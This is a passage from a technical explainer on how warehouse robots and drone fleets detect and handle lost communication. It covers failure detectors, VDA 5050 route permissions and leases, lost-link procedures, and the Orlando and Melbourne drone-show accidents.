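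Other robots can provide evidence too. *Lifeguard* (2017) describes a method for groups of servers in which the time-out starts long and shrinks as other members independently report the same suspicion. A robot could similarly shorten its wait when its neighbours have also lost contact with the coordinator. In *Lifeguard*, the time-out stays long for a member that isn't receiving messages promptly, because the fault may be its own. That makes sense for a server, but a robot with a failed radio would keep driving the longest, so it should slow down while it waits.

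### A level of suspicion

An accrual failure detector outputs a number that rises as the silence continues, instead of a yes or no. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) traces the idea to work by Défago and colleagues in 2003. The best-known version, the phi detector, keeps a record of recent gaps between heartbeats. From these it estimates P(t), the probability that a heartbeat will still arrive after a silence of length t. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the formula:

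φ(t) = −log₁₀ P(t)

A φ of 1 therefore means a 10% chance that the heartbeat is only late, 2 means 1%, and 3 means 0.1%. The robots in the invented warehouse wait for 17.28 million heartbeats a day, so a threshold of 3 would produce about 17,000 false alarms a day.

The accuracy of φ also depends on how well the detector models the gaps between heartbeats. With independent losses of 1%, each missed heartbeat adds 2 to φ, so three misses give 6 and five give 10. With the clustered losses described above, three misses give only 2.9 and five give 3.5. If losses are clustered, a detector that assumes independence would therefore greatly overstate the evidence that the coordinator had failed. The detectors that Wang and colleagues tested use different models of the gaps, including a simple histogram of past ones.

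The main advantage of a phi-type detector is that it can inform several decisions. *Optimally Self-Healing IoT Choreographies* (2019) describes one for networks of small devices, with the detector's settings based on each application's needs. A robot could use a low threshold for slowing down, which causes little disruption, and a high one for leaving its route.

### Slow down, hold, fall back

Staged responses work with a plain count of misses as well. In the invented warehouse, a robot could respond to a lasting silence like this:

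1. After two misses, it slows to 0.5 m/s and enters no new junction.
2. After five misses, it stops and holds its position, or first clears the junction if it is already in one.
3. After 30 seconds, it begins its full fallback behaviour, such as driving to its assigned bay.

Outside a junction, this robot comes to rest 6.75 metres from where it received the last heartbeat. It drives 4 metres at full speed, 1.9 metres while slowing down and less than 1 metre after that. A robot that drove at full speed until the fifth miss would need 12 metres, and one with a limit of three misses would need 8. Slowing down early gives the robot more time to decide and a shorter stopping distance. Holding also lets the fleet resume in place if the coordinator restarts within 30 seconds.

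VDA 5050 already includes a similar first stage. A robot nearing the end of its released route requests more and slows down if none arrives. This response depends on the remaining route rather than the heartbeat. A permission can also expire at a set time. A weakening signal can give even earlier warning. In the NASA trials, operators could order a drone home when they saw the signal weaken, before the link failed.

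The condition for returning to normal should be stricter than the condition for leaving it. Otherwise a robot at the edge of radio coverage will speed up and slow down every few seconds. Suppose the robot needs ten heartbeats in a row before it speeds up again. On a link that loses 1% of heartbeats independently, the next ten all arrive 90% of the time. On a link that loses 40%, that happens only 0.6% of the time, so the robot stays slow until the link improves.

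This caution causes little delay on a good network. Each false slowdown wastes about 7.5 seconds of driving time, so 1,700 of them waste 3.6 hours a day out of the fleet's 4,800 robot-hours. On a network with clustered losses, the 43,200 slowdowns would waste at least 90 hours, or about 2%. The 5,400 full stops would be a bigger problem, because robots behind a stopped one have to wait too. That network needs better radio coverage before the fleet relies on it.

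If the server fails, all 200 robots will go through these stages at the same time. Adding small random differences to their timers, as leader-election protocols do, would spread out their moves to the bays.

### Drones that expect silence

In some fleets, losing contact is part of normal operation. *SLEI3D* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for inspecting large structures with drones that can communicate only at close range and in direct line of sight. "Explorer" drones map the structure, "inspectors" photograph details, and a mobile ground station assigns areas and collects results. At each meeting, the robots agree on when and where to meet next, so a missed meeting serves the same purpose as a missed heartbeat.

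The system sets a maximum waiting time, which was 10 seconds in the failure simulations. If an explorer doesn't appear within that time, the ground station treats it as failed and continues without it. An explorer, by contrast, continues its own work after an inspector misses one meeting and treats the inspector as failed only after it misses a second.

In one simulation, an explorer failed 338 seconds into the mission. Another group took over its area and started again from the beginning, because the lost drone could not deliver its results. The mission took 1,215 seconds instead of 788. In another simulation, two of three inspectors failed, and the mission took 1,380 seconds instead of 1,006. The fleet finished both missions. The drones had really failed in these cases, but a healthy explorer that arrived 11 seconds late could trigger the same restart.

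In the opposite case, when the ground station is late, the explorer has to wait for it with no time limit. This avoids abandoning a station that is only delayed, which happened occasionally in the largest simulation. But if the station has failed, the explorer will hover until its battery runs low, so it needs a waiting limit based on its remaining energy and a fallback action for when it reaches that limit.

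Chen and colleagues acknowledge that robots following the waiting limit might overreact to temporary disruptions. They propose giving each robot a backup mesh radio, which passes messages from robot to robot and switches on when normal communication fails. A late drone could then report that it is still working. They do not report testing this radio. It would help most if it used a different frequency band from the main radio, because a jammer that covers both radios would block them both.

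## Permissions that outlast the connection

A robot that has lost contact with the coordinator can still drive safely if no other robot may use the floor ahead of it. In warehouse systems, the coordinator gives each robot sole use of a stretch of route and extends that stretch as the robot moves. If messages stop, the robot drives to the end of its stretch and waits there. It does this whether or not it has detected the failure, so avoiding other robots doesn't depend on a well-chosen time-out.

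### Base and horizon

VDA 5050 describes a route as a chain of nodes (points on the floor) and edges (the paths between them). Each order marks every node and edge as released or unreleased. The released ones come first and form the "base", which the robot may drive. The unreleased ones form the "horizon", which the coordinator can still change. The last node of the base is the decision point, where the robot must stop unless the coordinator has extended the base.

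Suppose a robot in the invented warehouse has an order for nodes A to E, and its base ends at C. Normally the coordinator releases D before the robot reaches C, and the robot drives through without braking. If the connection breaks while the robot is at A, it drives to C and stops. VDA requires a disconnected robot to keep its order and follow it to the last released node.

Each extension must start from the node where the robot's current base ends. If the message releasing D is lost and the next one starts from D, the robot rejects it because its base still ends at C. A lost extension can therefore stop a robot but cannot make it skip part of its route.

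The coordinator cannot take back any of the base, because a change sent over an unreliable wireless network might not arrive in time. VDA therefore requires it to assume that the robot has already driven the whole base. If the coordinator gave C to another robot and the message withdrawing C from the first robot got lost, both robots would drive there. The cancel command can get lost too.

All of this protects robots from each other only if their bases don't overlap, and VDA 5050 doesn't forbid overlaps. It leaves out traffic management logic and is not a safety standard. A buyer therefore has to ask the coordinator's vendor how the coordinator prevents overlaps, and the robots still need their own scanners and brakes in case the coordinator fails. If the order lets a robot swerve around obstacles, the reserved space must also be wider than the robot's path.

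During an outage, a robot will stand at its decision point. A coordinator should therefore release a junction only if it also releases a stopping place beyond it, and should never put a decision point in front of a fire exit.

### What a longer base costs

A longer base keeps a robot working through a longer outage. To drive at 2 m/s for 30 seconds without contact, a robot needs 60 metres of reserved lane, and 200 robots need 12 kilometres. According to van Duijkeren and colleagues, a typical base is quite short, for example up to 6 metres. A robot driving at 2 m/s covers 6 metres in 3 seconds, so a fleet with such bases stops almost as soon as it loses the coordinator.

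Long bases also reduce traffic in normal operation, because robots following each other must stay at least one base length apart if bases cannot overlap. The table shows the effect in the invented warehouse, ignoring the length of the robots.

| Base per robot | Outage it covers | Reserved lane for 200 robots | Most robots a minute in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 seconds at 2 m/s | 1.2 km | 20 |
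| 12 m | 6 seconds at 2 m/s | 2.4 km | 10 |
| 19 m | 30 seconds, if the robot slows to 0.5 m/s after two missed heartbeats | 3.8 km | 6 |
| 60 m | 30 seconds at 2 m/s | 12 km | 2 |

The main aisle has to carry 10 robots a minute, so its bases can be at most 12 metres long. Quiet storage aisles have room for longer ones. Slowing down early saves space, because the robot covers only about 19 metres in 30 seconds instead of 60 metres.

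A long base is also a bigger problem when a single robot breaks down. The broker's last will doesn't include the robot's position, so the coordinator has to keep the rest of the base closed until the robot reports again or someone finds it.

A fleet can allow for lost communication without reserving lanes. In *Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mayya and Egerstedt (2017) have the central system calculate how long each robot can keep moving without hitting another. The system sends this "safe time horizon" with every speed command, and if the link fails, the robot follows its last command for that long. They tested the method in simulation and on a team of wheeled robots. It gives robots the most time when they are far apart. Two robots 40 metres apart, each with a top speed of 2 m/s, cannot meet for at least 10 seconds, however they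 drive. At 12 metres, that falls to 3 seconds. In a busy aisle, the method would therefore give a robot about as much time as a short base.

### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless the granter renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of a server's files. A computer with a 10-second lease on a file can use its copy for 10 seconds without checking with the server. Before anyone can change the file, the server must get approval from every lease holder. If it cannot reach one of them, it waits for that lease to expire, so a crashed computer can delay a change for only a few seconds.

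Shorter leases reduce this delay but must be renewed more often. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton measured, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of its level without a lease, and longer leases reduced it little further.

VDA 5050 uses leases for shared zones. Version 3.0 introduced zones for robots that plan their own routes between waypoints (VDA, 2026). One type, the RELEASE zone, suits places such as a narrow passage or the area in front of a lift. A robot must request permission before it enters, even if its base leads through the zone. The coordinator can grant the request, queue it or reject it. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays out, so a robot that loses contact on its way to the zone stops at the border.

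A grant can include an expiry time, which the coordinator can extend by sending a later one. If the robot has not entered by that time, it must not enter. A robot that needs 2 metres to brake from 2 m/s must therefore start braking 2 metres before the border if it will not reach the border before the grant expires.

If the permission ends while the robot is inside, its behaviour depends on a setting for the zone.

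| Setting | What the robot does | How long it may occupy the zone |
|---|---|---|
| STOP (the default) | Stops and reports a critical error | Until it gets permission again or someone moves it |
| CONTINUE | Keeps following its route | Until it gets through; if its order ends inside the zone, it waits there for a new one |
| EVACUATE | Carries out a preset evacuation | Until it gets out, possibly by a different route |

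STOP is reasonable where people work close to the robots, but it would be a bad choice for the strip in front of a fire exit, where EVACUATE fits better. CONTINUE suits a junction, as long as the coordinator never ends a base inside it.

### Why an expired lease doesn't empty a zone

A robot may still be in a zone when its lease on that zone expires. A file lease is different because the holder stops using its copy at expiry, and the server can then go ahead with the change. Suppose a zone is 20 metres long and set to CONTINUE, and a robot enters at 0.5 m/s one second before its lease expires. It needs 40 seconds to cross, so it leaves 39 seconds after the lease expires. Because a pedestrian could stop it halfway and keep it there longer, no fixed waiting time makes it safe to send in the next robot.

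Expiry only guarantees that a robot still outside the zone will not enter it. Before the coordinator gives the zone to another robot, it also needs evidence that the zone is empty, such as a position report from beyond the exit. If the robot has lost its connection, that evidence has to come from another source, such as a sensor at the zone or a member of staff.

Withdrawing a permission early raises the same problem. Under VDA 5050, the coordinator must treat a revoked permission as still granted until the robot's status report shows it as revoked. If the revocation gets lost, the zone stays closed to other robots, which causes delays but is safe.

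The document is inconsistent about how a robot confirms a revocation. The coordinator must wait for the status "revoked", but the robot must delete the request from its report as soon as the revocation arrives. The robot may never send that status, so the two vendors have to agree on what counts as confirmation.

A robot may still be in a zone after deleting its zone request, because robots also delete their requests when a person takes over the controls. The coordinator should therefore check the robot's position as well.

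### Clock errors

VDA 5050 gives the expiry as a date and time, which each robot compares with its own clock. Suppose the coordinator's clock is one second fast and the robot's is one second slow. The lease then expires on the coordinator's clock two seconds before it expires on the robot's, and the robot may still enter during that time. Gray and Cheriton identified this combination as the dangerous one. The opposite errors only make the robot give up its permission too soon.

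If each clock can be wrong by one second, the coordinator has to wait 2 seconds after the expiry before it can rule out a late entry. Alternatively, the robot can stop relying on the lease 2 seconds early. Gray and Cheriton use this second approach in their formula for the time a holder can actually use:

usable time = lease term − time to deliver and process the message − allowance for clock error

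A robot with a 30-second lease can use it for 27.5 seconds, after subtracting half a second for message delay and 2 seconds for clock error. If these allowances add up to more than the lease term, the lease is useless.

An outage can make clock errors worse, because robots usually set their clocks over the network. A clock that loses 50 microseconds every second falls behind by 0.2 seconds in an hour and 4.3 seconds in a day. The coordinator therefore needs to allow for more clock error after a long outage.

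A coordinator that restarts after a crash has to honour the leases it granted before. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution, the coordinator remembers the longest lease term and waits that long before changing anything. In the invented warehouse, this would take 30 seconds plus the clock allowance. The old permissions to enter zones would then have expired, but the coordinator still wouldn't know anything about robots already inside. The wait also doesn't cover the bases, which never expire.

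### Changing a permission over a slow link

VDA's rule against withdrawing a base is cautious. A coordinator can be more flexible if it knows the longest time a message can take. *Toward distributed solutions for heterogeneous fleet coordination* (Palleschi, Mannucci and colleagues, 2020) describes a coordination method for unreliable links that Mannucci, Pallottino and Pecora designed in 2019. The coordinator looks for "critical sections", where the space two robots need overlaps, and decides which robot goes through each one first. It then calculates each robot's critical point, the farthest point the robot may currently reach. It repeats these steps at regular intervals and sends out the points that have changed. When two robots drive along an aisle in the same direction, the follower's critical point moves forward as the leader advances.

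The coordinator can also change which robot goes first. This may move a robot's critical point back, so the coordinator may do it only if that robot can still stop in time. Suppose a position report and a new command can each take up to one second to arrive. When the command arrives, a robot moving at 2 m/s may be 4 metres beyond its last reported position, and it needs another 2 metres to brake. The coordinator can therefore withdraw permission only for points more than 6 metres beyond that position.

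The method has been proven safe when messages are delayed but not lost. Palleschi and colleagues note that their variant keeps this guarantee if it allows for the worst-case message delay and uses cautious estimates of how robots brake.

When messages can be lost, a guarantee can only limit the probability of a collision, because no allowance for delay covers a message that never arrives. Suppose the coordinator sends a withdrawal three times, with the same loss rates as for the heartbeats earlier. All three messages are lost once in a million cases if losses are independent, but once in 400 if they are clustered. If the coordinator instead waits for the robot to confirm its new stopping point before letting the other robot go, a lost message causes a delay rather than a possible collision.

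Palleschi and colleagues also simulated robots that settle the order among themselves by radio, using fixed ranks. In a simple crossing with a short radio range, the lower-ranked robot arrived after 18.4 seconds, compared with 27.3 seconds under central control. But two robots that entered a long aisle from opposite ends were out of each other's radio range, so neither waited and they collided. They propose a small local coordinator mounted beside such an aisle. With its own radio and power supply, it might also keep the aisle working when the central system fails.

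In a follow-up, *On Provably Safe and Live Multirobot Coordination With Online Goal Posting*, Mannucci and Pallottino (2021) prove that a centrally controlled fleet can also avoid deadlock while receiving new goals.

### Keeping the order when robots run late

A plan with fixed times, like the reservation table described earlier, is wrong as soon as one robot runs late. Suppose robot A should pass a crossing ten seconds before robot B but is ten seconds late. Both arrive together if B keeps to its timetable, but if B follows the rule "cross after A" instead, it waits for A to pass.

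An action dependency graph stores a plan as rules of this kind. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) build one in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*. MAPF, or multi-agent path finding, is the planning of collision-free routes for many robots. They first link each robot's actions, such as driving one cell forward or turning, in order. Where two robots use the same cell, they then add a link from the action that takes the earlier robot out to the action that brings the later one in. A robot may enter a cell only after the previous robot has left it completely and reported this.

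The links must not form a loop. If four robots fill a square of four cells and each has to move into the next cell clockwise, each must wait for the one ahead, so none can start. The planner can detect such a loop in the graph before any robot moves and look for another solution. In a graph without loops, at least one remaining action can always proceed without waiting for another robot.

*CREST* (2026) uses the graph to rearrange warehouse shelves, and states that movements cannot collide if the graph has no loops and every movement respects the links. According to *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), execution stays safe however late any robot runs, as long as the delay is finite and the original plan had no conflicts. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that the graph gives the same protection against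 delays as the reservation tables common in industry.

Hönig and colleagues tested their method in a simulator from Amazon Robotics with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 packing stations. They recorded no collisions, and the stations were busy 24% of the time, compared with 9% when every robot had to wait for all the others after each step. They also ran six real robots together with six simulated ones. During the run they added an unexpected obstacle and changed one robot's top speed, and again no robots collided.

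Waiting only for the robots ahead matters more in larger fleets. *Provably Safe and Deadlock-Free Execution of Multi-Robot Plans under Delaying Disturbances* (Cap, Gregoire and Frazzoli, 2016) compares a rule that keeps the planned order with one that stops the whole team whenever any robot has to stop. If each of n robots is independently held up for a share q of the time, stopping the whole team multiplies journey times by 1/(1 − q)ⁿ. For 200 robots that each lose 1% of their time, journeys take about 7.5 times as long. If the robots never had to wait for each other, journeys would take only 1% longer. In simulations with 10 to 50 robots, the order-keeping rule stayed close to this ideal even when disturbances were frequent.

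### When the robot ahead never moves

These results assume that a robot that stops will eventually move again. Cap and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their proof that every robot reaches its goal. A robot that stops because of a pedestrian or a short radio dropout meets this condition. *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints* (2013) covers a robot that brakes unexpectedly at an intersection, for instance because of a momentary communication failure. If the robots keep their fixed priorities, they don't collide and all of them eventually get through.

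A robot that has stopped at its decision point might not move for hours. Suppose robot A loses contact 50 metres before the crossing, where its base ends. Robot B has to wait for A, and robot C for B, even though the crossing is empty. The links still prevent collisions, but they also stop robots that A doesn't physically block.

The coordinator can resolve this by changing the order. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) describes a graph whose links can be reversed when a robot runs late. Van Duijkeren and colleagues note that this method keeps the plan free of deadlock. When A is silent, the coordinator can safely send B first if the crossing is in A's horizon, because A will not enter it without a new message. If the crossing is in A's base, A might start moving at any moment, so B has to wait until someone has checked on A. This is another reason to keep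 bases short near busy crossings.

If the coordinator fails, nobody can reverse a link. In the system that Hönig and colleagues built, robots report each finished action to a central monitor, which then releases the next actions. Without the monitor, each robot completes the actions already in its queue and stops. A robot that meets an unexpected obstacle empties its queue and waits indefinitely for a new plan.

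Robots could instead carry their part of the graph and report finished actions directly to the robots waiting for them. Van Duijkeren and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no open standard existed for such coordination between robots, so a fleet with robots from different manufacturers would need a custom solution. Even with direct reports, if A had broken down completely, B would never receive A's report and would keep waiting at the empty crossing.

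## Lost-link procedures for drones flying in numbers

A truck can wait for hours at the end of its released route, but a drone's battery lasts only minutes. Regulators and operators have therefore written procedures for a lost link, the loss of the command link between an uncrewed aircraft and its operator. Most of these procedures are written for a single aircraft and can fail when 30 drones follow them at once.

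### One drone on its own

A small drone typically follows these steps:

1. It waits, usually by hovering, in case the link comes back.
2. It climbs to a set height that clears the trees and buildings on its way.
3. It flies back to its launch point, or diverts to a closer site if the battery is too low.
4. It descends and lands.
5. If it can't land under control and is about to leave its permitted area, it ends the flight, for instance by cutting its motors and opening a parachute.

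The fifth step, flight termination, is a last resort because nobody can choose exactly where the drone comes down.

Open-source autopilots such as PX4 and ArduPilot make these steps configurable. The operator sets how long the link must be lost before the drone responds, what it does next and how high it flies on the way back. Copying the same settings to a whole fleet gives every drone the same return height.

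Large uncrewed aircraft that share the sky with airliners follow a different sequence. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes it for cargo flights. The aircraft waits out a "decision time" before it treats the link as lost. Its transponder, the device that identifies it to air traffic control, then switches to code 7400. The aircraft generally stays on its current route for a set period, then starts its contingency route, which may be a diversion, a holding pattern or the rest of its flight plan. If the link returns, the remote pilot and the controller have to agree on how the aircraft rejoins normal traffic.

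A 2020 working paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets the decision time at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 4 minutes elsewhere. Under guidance that the US standards body RTCA published in 2023, an arriving aircraft keeps to the route controllers already expect, instead of turning for home as a small drone does. It continues to the last point a controller cleared it to, completes its standard arrival route if it is on one, flies the published approach in its flight plan and lands.

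### Why controllers want predictability

A controller cannot instruct an aircraft that has lost its link, so the controller has to move other aircraft out of its way. That requires knowing where it will fly and when it will turn. In interviews for an earlier FAA project, controllers also wanted to know how long an aircraft would be out of contact before it showed code 7400, and what it would do if the link never came back.

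Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, tested how much time controllers need. Controllers managed simulated traffic between airports while an uncrewed aircraft lost its link. After the lost-link code, 7400, appeared, they waited 1 or 4 minutes to learn the aircraft's route. The aircraft then left its original course 2 or 4 minutes later. Controllers received the route on paper, by voice from the remote pilot, or automatically on their system.

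The controllers could accept a 4-minute wait for the route but preferred 1 minute. They wanted at least 4 minutes between receiving it and the first turn, and more if possible. When they had only 2 minutes, the aircraft often turned before they had entered its new route into the system. They strongly preferred to receive the route automatically.

Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within 2 minutes and allowing no turn for at least 4 minutes after that. The 4-minute figure is better supported, because the shorter period in the experiment caused a visible problem. The 2-minute figure is a compromise between the two delays tested, neither of which was 2 minutes.

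Under the two limits together, an aircraft may fly on for 6 minutes after showing code 7400, covering 20 nautical miles at 200 knots. Adding ICAO's 4-minute decision time brings the total to 10 minutes and about 33 nautical miles. These times do not suit small drones, because a delivery drone at 15 m/s would cover 5.4 kilometres in 6 minutes, which may take it past its destination.

A four-minute wait before the first turn may be too short when several large aircraft lose contact together. Suppose a controller needs 40 seconds to enter each new route, and so can enter six in four minutes. If a satellite fault cuts off ten aircraft in the same sector and the controller receives all their routes at once, four will turn before the controller has entered their routes. Staggering the first turns would help, but only if the operators had agreed on an order beforehand.

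Sakakeeny and colleagues built a simulation to measure how much a lost-link aircraft disrupts a busy area. They used Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, a cargo hub close to two large passenger airports. The simulated aircraft flew nine routes: four normal arrivals, four that followed current lost-link procedures, and one that took a more cautious path through quieter airspace. Eleven aircraft flew each route at ten-minute intervals, for a total of 99 flights. Around them, the simulation replayed about 4,700 real flights from 18 January 2022, a day with few storms. The researchers mainly measured how many other aircraft each simulated aircraft came too close to, and where.

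Replayed traffic cannot move aside, so the number of these conflicts measures the work left to controllers rather than likely accidents. The design also spaces out the aircraft that lose contact, so the results show little about what happens when many lose contact at once. Every simulated aircraft had to use the same runway approach, because only one end of one runway had a landing system suitable for an aircraft with no pilot on board to see the ground, so several aircraft with lost links would all head for the same runway.

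### Thirty drones and one pad

The same bottleneck is easier to calculate for small drones. Suppose 30 delivery drones are working within 2 kilometres of a single landing pad when their ground station fails. They fly home at 10 m/s, so a drone 2 kilometres away needs 200 seconds. If each drone first takes 40 seconds to wait and climb, all of them can reach the pad within 4 minutes. Each landing occupies the pad for one minute, and each drone can stay in the air for 20 minutes after losing the link.

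If all the drones return at the same height, they fly home in straight lines that meet above the pad. If their arrivals are spread evenly over 200 seconds, one arrives about every 7 seconds. While the first is landing, about nine more reach the same point at the same height. If each drone returned to its own pad, their paths could still cross on the way.

Giving each drone its own height separates them, but the number of usable heights is limited. Small drones in the United States generally have to stay below 400 feet, or about 122 metres. Nineteen levels spaced 5 metres apart fit between 30 and 120 metres. Thirty levels in the same range would be only 3.1 metres apart, and if each drone's height could be wrong by 2 metres, two neighbours could collide. An operator with 30 drones could instead split them into two groups of 15 that use the same levels, one on each side of the pad, as long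 as each drone works only on its own side.

A drone that descends through the stack can hit one waiting below it, so the drones should wait beside the pad and keep the air above it clear. Separate heights don't decide who lands first, so the drones also need landing times. A simple rule is that drone 1 lands 4 minutes after losing the link, drone 2 after 5 minutes, and so on. This works if all of them lose contact at once. But if drone 5 loses its link at 12:00 and drone 4 at 12:01, both will land at 12:08.

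Fixed clock times avoid this. Drone 5 could have the landing slots at 5 and 35 minutes past every hour, no matter when its link fails. But a drone that loses its link alone may have to wait almost half an hour for its slot while the pad is empty. That is longer than its battery allows, so it also needs another place to land.

No schedule can land all 30 drones on this pad. The first landing starts at minute 4 and the last must finish by minute 20, which leaves time for only 16 landings.

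| Return plan | On the way home | At the pad | Landings within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common height, no landing times | Paths converge | Drones meet at one point | No reliable number, because drones may collide |
| Assigned heights, no landing times | Separate levels once each drone has climbed | Two drones may descend together | No reliable number, for the same reason |
| Assigned heights and times, one pad | Separate levels once each drone has climbed | One drone lands at a time | 16 |
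| Assigned heights and times, two pads | Separate levels once each drone has climbed | One drone lands at a time on each pad | All 30 |

The operator can add a second pad, halve the landing interval or store a separate emergency site in each of the other 14 drones. The operator can also launch only as many drones as can land in time. That number is the time left after the flight home, divided by the landing interval and multiplied by the number of pads.

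Assigning each drone its own height reduces the need for onboard collision avoidance but does not eliminate it, because the drones still pass through each other's heights while they climb.

### A search that continues without some of its drones

When drones searching for a missing person have to fly home, somebody still has to search the areas they leave. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for bringing drones home safely while the search of those areas continues. Each drone has a mission computer that plans the search with the other drones, and a separate safety monitor that can override the computer. The monitor rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed, and the drone broadcasts these ratings to the others.

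A drone with a serious fault enters a contingency state. If it can still navigate and fly under control, it returns to base; otherwise, it makes an emergency landing. A drone with a weak motor may stay in the air at reduced speed and relay radio messages. When a drone makes an emergency landing or its heartbeat signal stops for too long, the others remove it from their list of active members and divide its search area among themselves.

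The drones divide the work by bidding for tasks, and the lowest bid wins. Each drone's bid rises with its distance from the task and includes a penalty for poor health. A degraded drone's bid is infinite for work that needs agile flying, so it never wins that work, but only moderately higher for relaying messages. In the paper's example, a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor limits the drone's speed within 100 milliseconds, and the other drones reassign its area within half a second.

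A drone that stops communicating may still be in the air after the others have removed it from the swarm. If it has lost contact with the swarm's radio network, its monitor sends it back to base, so the drones that take over its area must also avoid its return path.

The swarm returns home if it loses the radio network connecting the drones, but not if it loses only the ground station, because the drones can continue planning among themselves. The design allows for a ground relay that extends this network, and drones that depend on the relay would all turn back together if it failed. For that case, each drone has its own height band based on its ID number. The design does not assign landing times, so 30 drones sharing one pad would still have the problem described above.

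Giacomossi and colleagues have not built or flown the system. They checked the design on paper, followed one fault through it step by step, and modelled its reliability. Their target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash per 10 million flight hours for each drone. The main calculation is:

crash rate ≈ rate of flight-computer faults × share of faults the monitor misses + rate of dangerous monitor failures

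The model assumes 10⁻⁴ flight-computer faults and 10⁻⁸ dangerous monitor failures per hour. To stay below 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of faults. Nobody has measured whether it would. The model also assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, but a shared power supply could make both fail together.

The calculation leaves out a second fault on the way home. Giacomossi and colleagues put its probability at up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute return and write that this is below the 10⁻⁷ target, although it is 170 times larger. Their conclusion can still hold for a single drone, because the second fault matters only after a first one. If first faults occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the combined rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if a failed relay sends 30 drones home together, the chance that at least one has a flight-computer fault during the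 return is about 1 in 2,000. The monitor should catch most of these faults, but the single-drone model does not cover this case.

The extra hardware also makes the design too heavy for small drones. It is meant for aircraft above 10 kilograms, while the light-show drones in Orlando weighed about 1 kilogram each.

### Light shows and mismatched plans

In a light show, each drone stores its own flight path. The paths are designed to keep the drones apart as long as all of them start in the right places and follow the same clock. A drone that loses its link during the show may therefore be safer finishing its path than turning for home through the formation, provided every drone has a correct plan that matches the others.

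Several drones crossed paths and collided during take-off at a show in Orlando in December 2024. The NTSB first reported that a file of flight paths had not been sent, but WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the agency later found the probable cause to be the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch area. The centre in the software was about 5 metres off, which led the system to assign drones to the wrong flight paths.

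The misalignment, which included the 7-degree rotation, brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. In a big show, a small rotation can move drones a long way. A 7-degree turn moves a point 150 metres from the centre by about 18 metres.

If every drone has the same wrong centre and heading, the formation can stay intact but fly too close to people. Drones can collide if their plans do not match each other or do not match the drones' positions on the ground. The investigators found that only 498 of the 500 drones received the update when the crew adjusted the show's centre. WDBO does not report whether the other two were the ones the crew removed before take-off. If they were, the missed update cannot explain the collisions, and the wrong path assignments are the more likely cause.

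A third mismatch concerned the geofence, a stored boundary that limits where drones may fly. Twelve days before the show, the operator, Sky Elements, had reduced the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. A fleet's emergency rules can contain a mistake like this that normal flights never reveal, because the drones do not reach the boundary.

Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check these settings. It has since added more setup time, more pilot training and a check by the chief pilot or second-in-command before launch. Software could make some of the same checks. Each drone could report the version of its flight plan and geofence, and compare its measured position with the start of its path. With a tolerance of 1 metre, a 5-metre error would block the launch. The position check would miss some heading errors, because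 a drone near the centre of the rotation would still be close to its planned starting point. Somebody also has to compare the whole show with a map of the site.

Once a show is in trouble, neither pausing nor continuing is always safe. In Orlando, the drones the pilot allowed to finish the show landed without further incident. In Melbourne in July 2023, another pilot ordered a swarm of 500 drones to hold position after some had drifted and collided. *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, reports that the wind was stronger than the drones' published limit. While many drones were holding, the control computer lost contact with almost 400, and most of those fell into the harbour. The operator lost 427 drones in all.

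The wind caused the first collisions, so the order to hold did not start the accident. But hovering is a poor fallback for a drone that cannot resist the wind, and here the whole fleet faced the same wind. The pilot's screen showed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know it was there, and the software gave no warning. Rules for such shows should set a wind limit above which the drones land at prepared sites, because neither holding nor a long flight home will work in such wind.

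### The status of Part 108

The FAA's planned Part 108 rule would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight in the United States. The agency published its proposal in August 2025. It missed the 7 December 2026 deadline for issuing the final rule, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). On 8 December, the rule was still under review at the White House office that examines federal regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

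The final requirements for lost links are therefore not public, so a designer cannot yet show that a fleet meets them. The proposal indicates what the FAA intended, but the final text may differ. Operators still need waivers or other individual approvals to fly beyond line of sight.

Much of the dispute over the proposal concerns right of way. Under some conditions, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) lists exceptions, including aircraft landing at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position.

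A pilot can give way to a drone that has lost its link only after seeing it and judging where it will go. That is difficult with one small drone that turns for home without warning, and harder with 30. A drone that could detect other aircraft by itself would still be able to do so after losing its link, whereas one that relied on a ground service for traffic information would lose that information.

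## Moving safely by local sensing and swarm rules

A robot that can detect its neighbours can avoid hitting them without a coordinator, or even a radio, by applying a fixed rule to the positions it senses. If every robot nearby applies the same rule, they can coordinate their movements without exchanging messages. The best-known rules either give each robot its own area of floor or divide the swerving needed to avoid a collision between the robots.

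### Dividing the floor

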